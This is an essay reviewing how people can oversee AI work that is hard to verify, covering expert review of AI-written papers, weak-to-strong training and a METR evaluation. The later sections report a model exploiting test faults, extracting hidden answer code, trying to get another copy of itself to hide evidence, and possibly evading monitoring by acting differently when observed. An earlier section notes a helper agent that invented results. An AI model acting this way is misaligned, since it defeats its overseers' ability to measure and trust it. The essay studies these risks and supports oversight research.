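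Specifications can have the same kind of weakness. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The programmer can fix this by also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input. It is much harder to specify an app that people will enjoy using.

*Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A program can check that the venue has enough seats and that the costs fit the budget, but a plan could pass both checks and still be bad. The proposal to make work checkable doesn't help much when people can't say in advance what a good result would be. It also doesn't explain why grandmasters and forecasters can reasonably rely on systems whose answers they can't easily check.

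### Relying on expert judgement

Another view is that much valuable work is hard to check, so people will still need expert judgement or new methods of oversight. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that automatically scored tests leave out essential parts of research, such as choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and recognising when to start over.

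In one test, agents using Claude Opus 4.8 tried to answer two research questions from papers that were not yet public. For each question, they had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing to find an answer and write a paper. The original authors graded the results as they would for a leading conference, giving one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

For one question, the agent had to find a way to detect when a certain kind of model was receiving data unlike its training data. The agent tried several signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no signal could work. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". An automatic check could easily have missed the problem, because the experiments ran properly and the results were reproducible.

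The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the lead researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably, as they acknowledge. But the papers had serious faults, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when the researchers repeated one of the tests with it.

The study is less helpful on whether experts can judge a system that is better than they are, because the graders had worked on the same questions for months and were reading papers much worse than their own. A radiologist who sees a prediction from a more accurate system has a harder task. In the experiments on radiologists and chess players, people often handled such advice badly.

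Experts also disagree with one another. Kirgis and colleagues describe tests in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. Researchers who have studied the same question as a paper are probably better judges of it, but few papers could have such reviewers.

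Expert review is also slow. If an agent writes a paper every six days and an expert needs two days to review one, three agents will take up all her time. Gusev and Bernal Neira ran into this problem when they let groups of agents work on theoretical research. They found no major scientific errors in the output they had checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months.

AI reviewers might do some of this work. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, they identified many of the faults that the human experts later criticised, though the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. The agents' own reviewer never accepted either paper, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right. To find out whether AI reviewers can judge quality, researchers would need to give them good papers as well.

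### Training a strong model with a weak one

Researchers have also tried to supervise strong systems through training. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) proposed having a small model supervise a larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. It reports that GPT-4, trained on answers from a model at the level of the much weaker GPT-2, typically closed about half of the performance gap on language tasks. On chess puzzles, the best method was bootstrapping, in which each model trains a slightly stronger one.

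Later methods have closed more of the gap. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a program to predict from a weak model's internal activity which of its answers were right. A strong model then learned only from the answers the program rated most likely to be right. In one chess experiment, the weak model solved 7 per cent of the test puzzles. The strong model solved 44 per cent after this training, compared with 40 per cent when it trained on the same number of correct answers.

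The researchers can explain only part of this surprising result. Some of the weak model's moves that the dataset marked as wrong were better than the dataset's own answers, according to Stockfish. But training on the dataset's answers to the same puzzles lowered the score only from 44.1 to 43.6 per cent, so most of the gain came from the choice of puzzles. The program tended to choose easier puzzles, but training on equally easy ones picked at random didn't help a model of this size. The method worked less well with another family of models, where the strong model reached 41.5 per cent, compared with 54.5 per cent when trained on correct answers.

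The program that selects the answers has to learn from examples with known correct answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also found that it was less reliable on a different kind of task, for example when it learned from multiple-choice questions and then judged chess moves. The method is therefore more useful for supervising new cases of a familiar task than for judging work that nobody yet knows how to grade.

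### Systems that exploit the test

A more fundamental objection is that chess engines and weather models are misleading examples for general-purpose AI. A chess engine has no representation of its user, so its errors don't depend on what the user will check. A capable agent might recognise a test and behave differently when it thinks it isn't being observed. Its test record would then be poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

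The best evidence for this objection comes from a report on GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, though the report doesn't compare agents with chess engines. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited faults in the tests or used forbidden methods. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same setup.

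| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

These three estimates come from the same set of attempts, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them reliable. People scoring a weather model don't face a comparable decision, because the model can't lower its measured error by tampering with the thermometer.

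METR also reports that the model concealed misbehaviour. In incidents OpenAI disclosed to METR, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported such behaviour. But it warns that if future models misbehave much less often, that could be more concerning, because they may have learned to avoid detection.

A better record could lower the chance that a model has faults but raise the chance that it is hiding them, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of being reliable, a 40 per cent chance of having open faults, and a 10 per cent chance of having faults that it hides. It would pass a test 90 per cent of the time if it were reliable or hiding its faults, but only 10 per cent of the time if its faults were open. If the model passes, the chance that it has either kind of fault falls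 from 50 to about 22 per cent, but the chance that it is hiding faults rises from 10 to about 16 per cent.

The evidence for this objection has limits. METR notes that the wording of the tasks may affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions. And a model that exploits a test may have learned what its training rewarded, like the adversary that beat KataGo, without trying to deceive anybody.

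The objection also doesn't explain the failures in Kirgis and colleagues' study. They found no significant attempts to exploit the grading, and the agents abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Five times, a helper agent invented or misreported results, but the agent in charge caught this each time. The papers were bad because of poor judgement, which an honest agent can also have.

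Even so, the possibility of hidden misbehaviour limits what users can learn from experience. A grandmaster can test her engine on positions she chooses, and the engine won't play differently because she is testing it. METR says that pre-release tests can't show whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring. Finding out would require extensive access to the developer's internal systems, which ordinary users don't have.
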